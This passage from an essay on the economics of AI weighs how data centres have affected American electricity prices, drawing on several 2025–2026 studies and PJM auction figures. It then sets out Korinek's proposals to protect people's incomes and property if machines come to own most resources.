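AI could also make these resources less scarce. People use less than a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun, so energy use could in principle grow a great deal. Better crops could produce more food on the same fields, and robots could build homes where few people can live now. If the amount of usable land doubled and people kept their half share, that share could support twice as many people.

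This helps only as long as supply keeps up with demand. An economy that grew by 20% a year would use 1,000 times as much energy after about 38 years if it didn't become more efficient. Solar panels would compete with food crops for land long before the economy used all the sunlight. People would then depend on land-use rules, or on it being cheaper for machines to build in deserts or in space.

### What data centres have done to electricity prices

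Households and AI already compete for electricity. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024 and could use 9% to 17% by 2030 (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*).

More demand for electricity can lower bills, because it spreads the fixed costs of the grid over more kilowatt-hours. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. The fixed cost falls to 8.8 cents if the grid needs $10 million a year of new equipment to serve the data centre, but rises to 12 cents if it needs $50 million.

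Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres lowered the average household's electricity rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024. Companies may build where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres' effect on prices look more favourable than it is. To avoid this bias, the researchers used a 1947 plan for interstate highways to predict where data centres would be built, assuming the plan had no other effect on electricity prices. The plan is a fairly weak predictor, but a test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. The researchers warn that the effect could reverse if the power supply became constrained.

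Data centres may have started to push up American electricity prices in 2025. Retail prices rose by 2.5% more than inflation that year, and *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) describes the year as a possible turning point, when data centres began to outpace some regional grids. The national increase had several causes, so it doesn't show how much data centres contributed.

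Wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators, have responded more clearly. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated the electricity market hour by hour with and without data centres. They found that data centres had raised average wholesale prices by 2% to 6%, and could raise them by 20% to 50% by 2028, depending on how many data centres companies build and how heavily they use them. Their estimate of the past increase holds the supply of power plants fixed, so it doesn't account for plants that companies built because of the extra demand. Kay and colleagues consider the effect on household bills ambiguous, because bills also cover the fixed costs.

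Studies of local retail prices disagree. Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci's *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* (2026) found that ten more data centres raise prices in a utility's area by 13%, and that households face larger increases than businesses. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 42 utilities and found the opposite pattern, with data centres adding $5.40 per megawatt-hour to industrial prices between 2020 and 2025 but $1.70 to residential ones (as described in Market Business News, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). The residential increase is about 4% of the total rise in residential prices, and adds $1.70 a month to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) called the evidence for large local increases in household bills "weak,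 mixed, and small in magnitude."

The largest effects seem to be in PJM, a grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, according to Hammer, in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*. In July 2026 it was $325, and it would have been about $555 without a price cap. The auction still secured less power than PJM wanted.

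Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the costs of four auctions to data centres. That would be about $110 per person a year if divided equally among 67 million people. Households won't pay all of it, because businesses share the cost and some utilities own power plants that receive the payments. E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* reports that a study for an association of electric utilities concluded that PJM is the only area where data centres have raised rates.

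Some of the burden comes from the rules for dividing grid costs. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that a Cornell study found data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025. Utilities often divide such costs according to past consumption, and planned data centres have none. Regulators could change that rule without building power plants. The study also found that data centres could avoid costly upgrades by using less power during 22 hours of peak demand a year.

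Data centres have raised some people's electricity bills, mostly where the grid was already short of capacity, but the increases are far too small to show that AI is making households poor. People own the data centres and use what they produce, so the increases aren't evidence of machines competing with people on their own account either. They do show that power can be scarce for a few years at a time. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which followed American counties from 2010 to 2024, found that power infrastructure took about three years to respond after the first data centres arrived. If demand for computing doubled every year, it would grow eightfold in that time.

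### Incomes, reserved property and different technology

The first of Korinek's three suggestions for protecting people is to pay everyone a regular income that covers subsistence. In his model, taxing rent and giving the revenue to people has the same effect as giving them the land. If machines owned everything, a 56% tax would support as many people as there were before the machines came. Taxing land also has an advantage over taxing equipment because owners can't respond by producing less land.

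The payment would have to rise with the price of what people need. If food, housing and energy became 5% more expensive each year and the payment stayed the same, it would buy half as much after 14 years. Linking the payment to an index of all consumer prices might not prevent this, since cheaper software could offset the rising cost of food in the index.

Korinek's second proposal is to reserve some property for people and bar them from transferring it to machines. This would stop them from selling their land for a price that seems generous now and having nothing to live on later. For energy, which people use up, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving them permanent rights to a certain amount each year.

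People's half of the land would support only 0.5 people if they had to use it entirely by themselves, and 0.93 if they could rent it to machines but never sell it. Banning sales but allowing rental therefore seems better than a strict reservation, at least while people can enforce the leases. Everyone would also need a share of the reserved land, because land owned by a few rich families wouldn't support everyone else.

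Finally, governments could steer technology, for instance by funding tools that make people more productive or machines that use less land and energy. If people's productivity doubled in the example where they own half the land, the number of people would rise from 0.93 to 1.18. But if machines owned all the land, a person would have to do twice as much work as a machine to live on her wages. Tools that raise people's productivity without doing the work themselves are unlikely to make people that productive, so people without land would still need another source of income.
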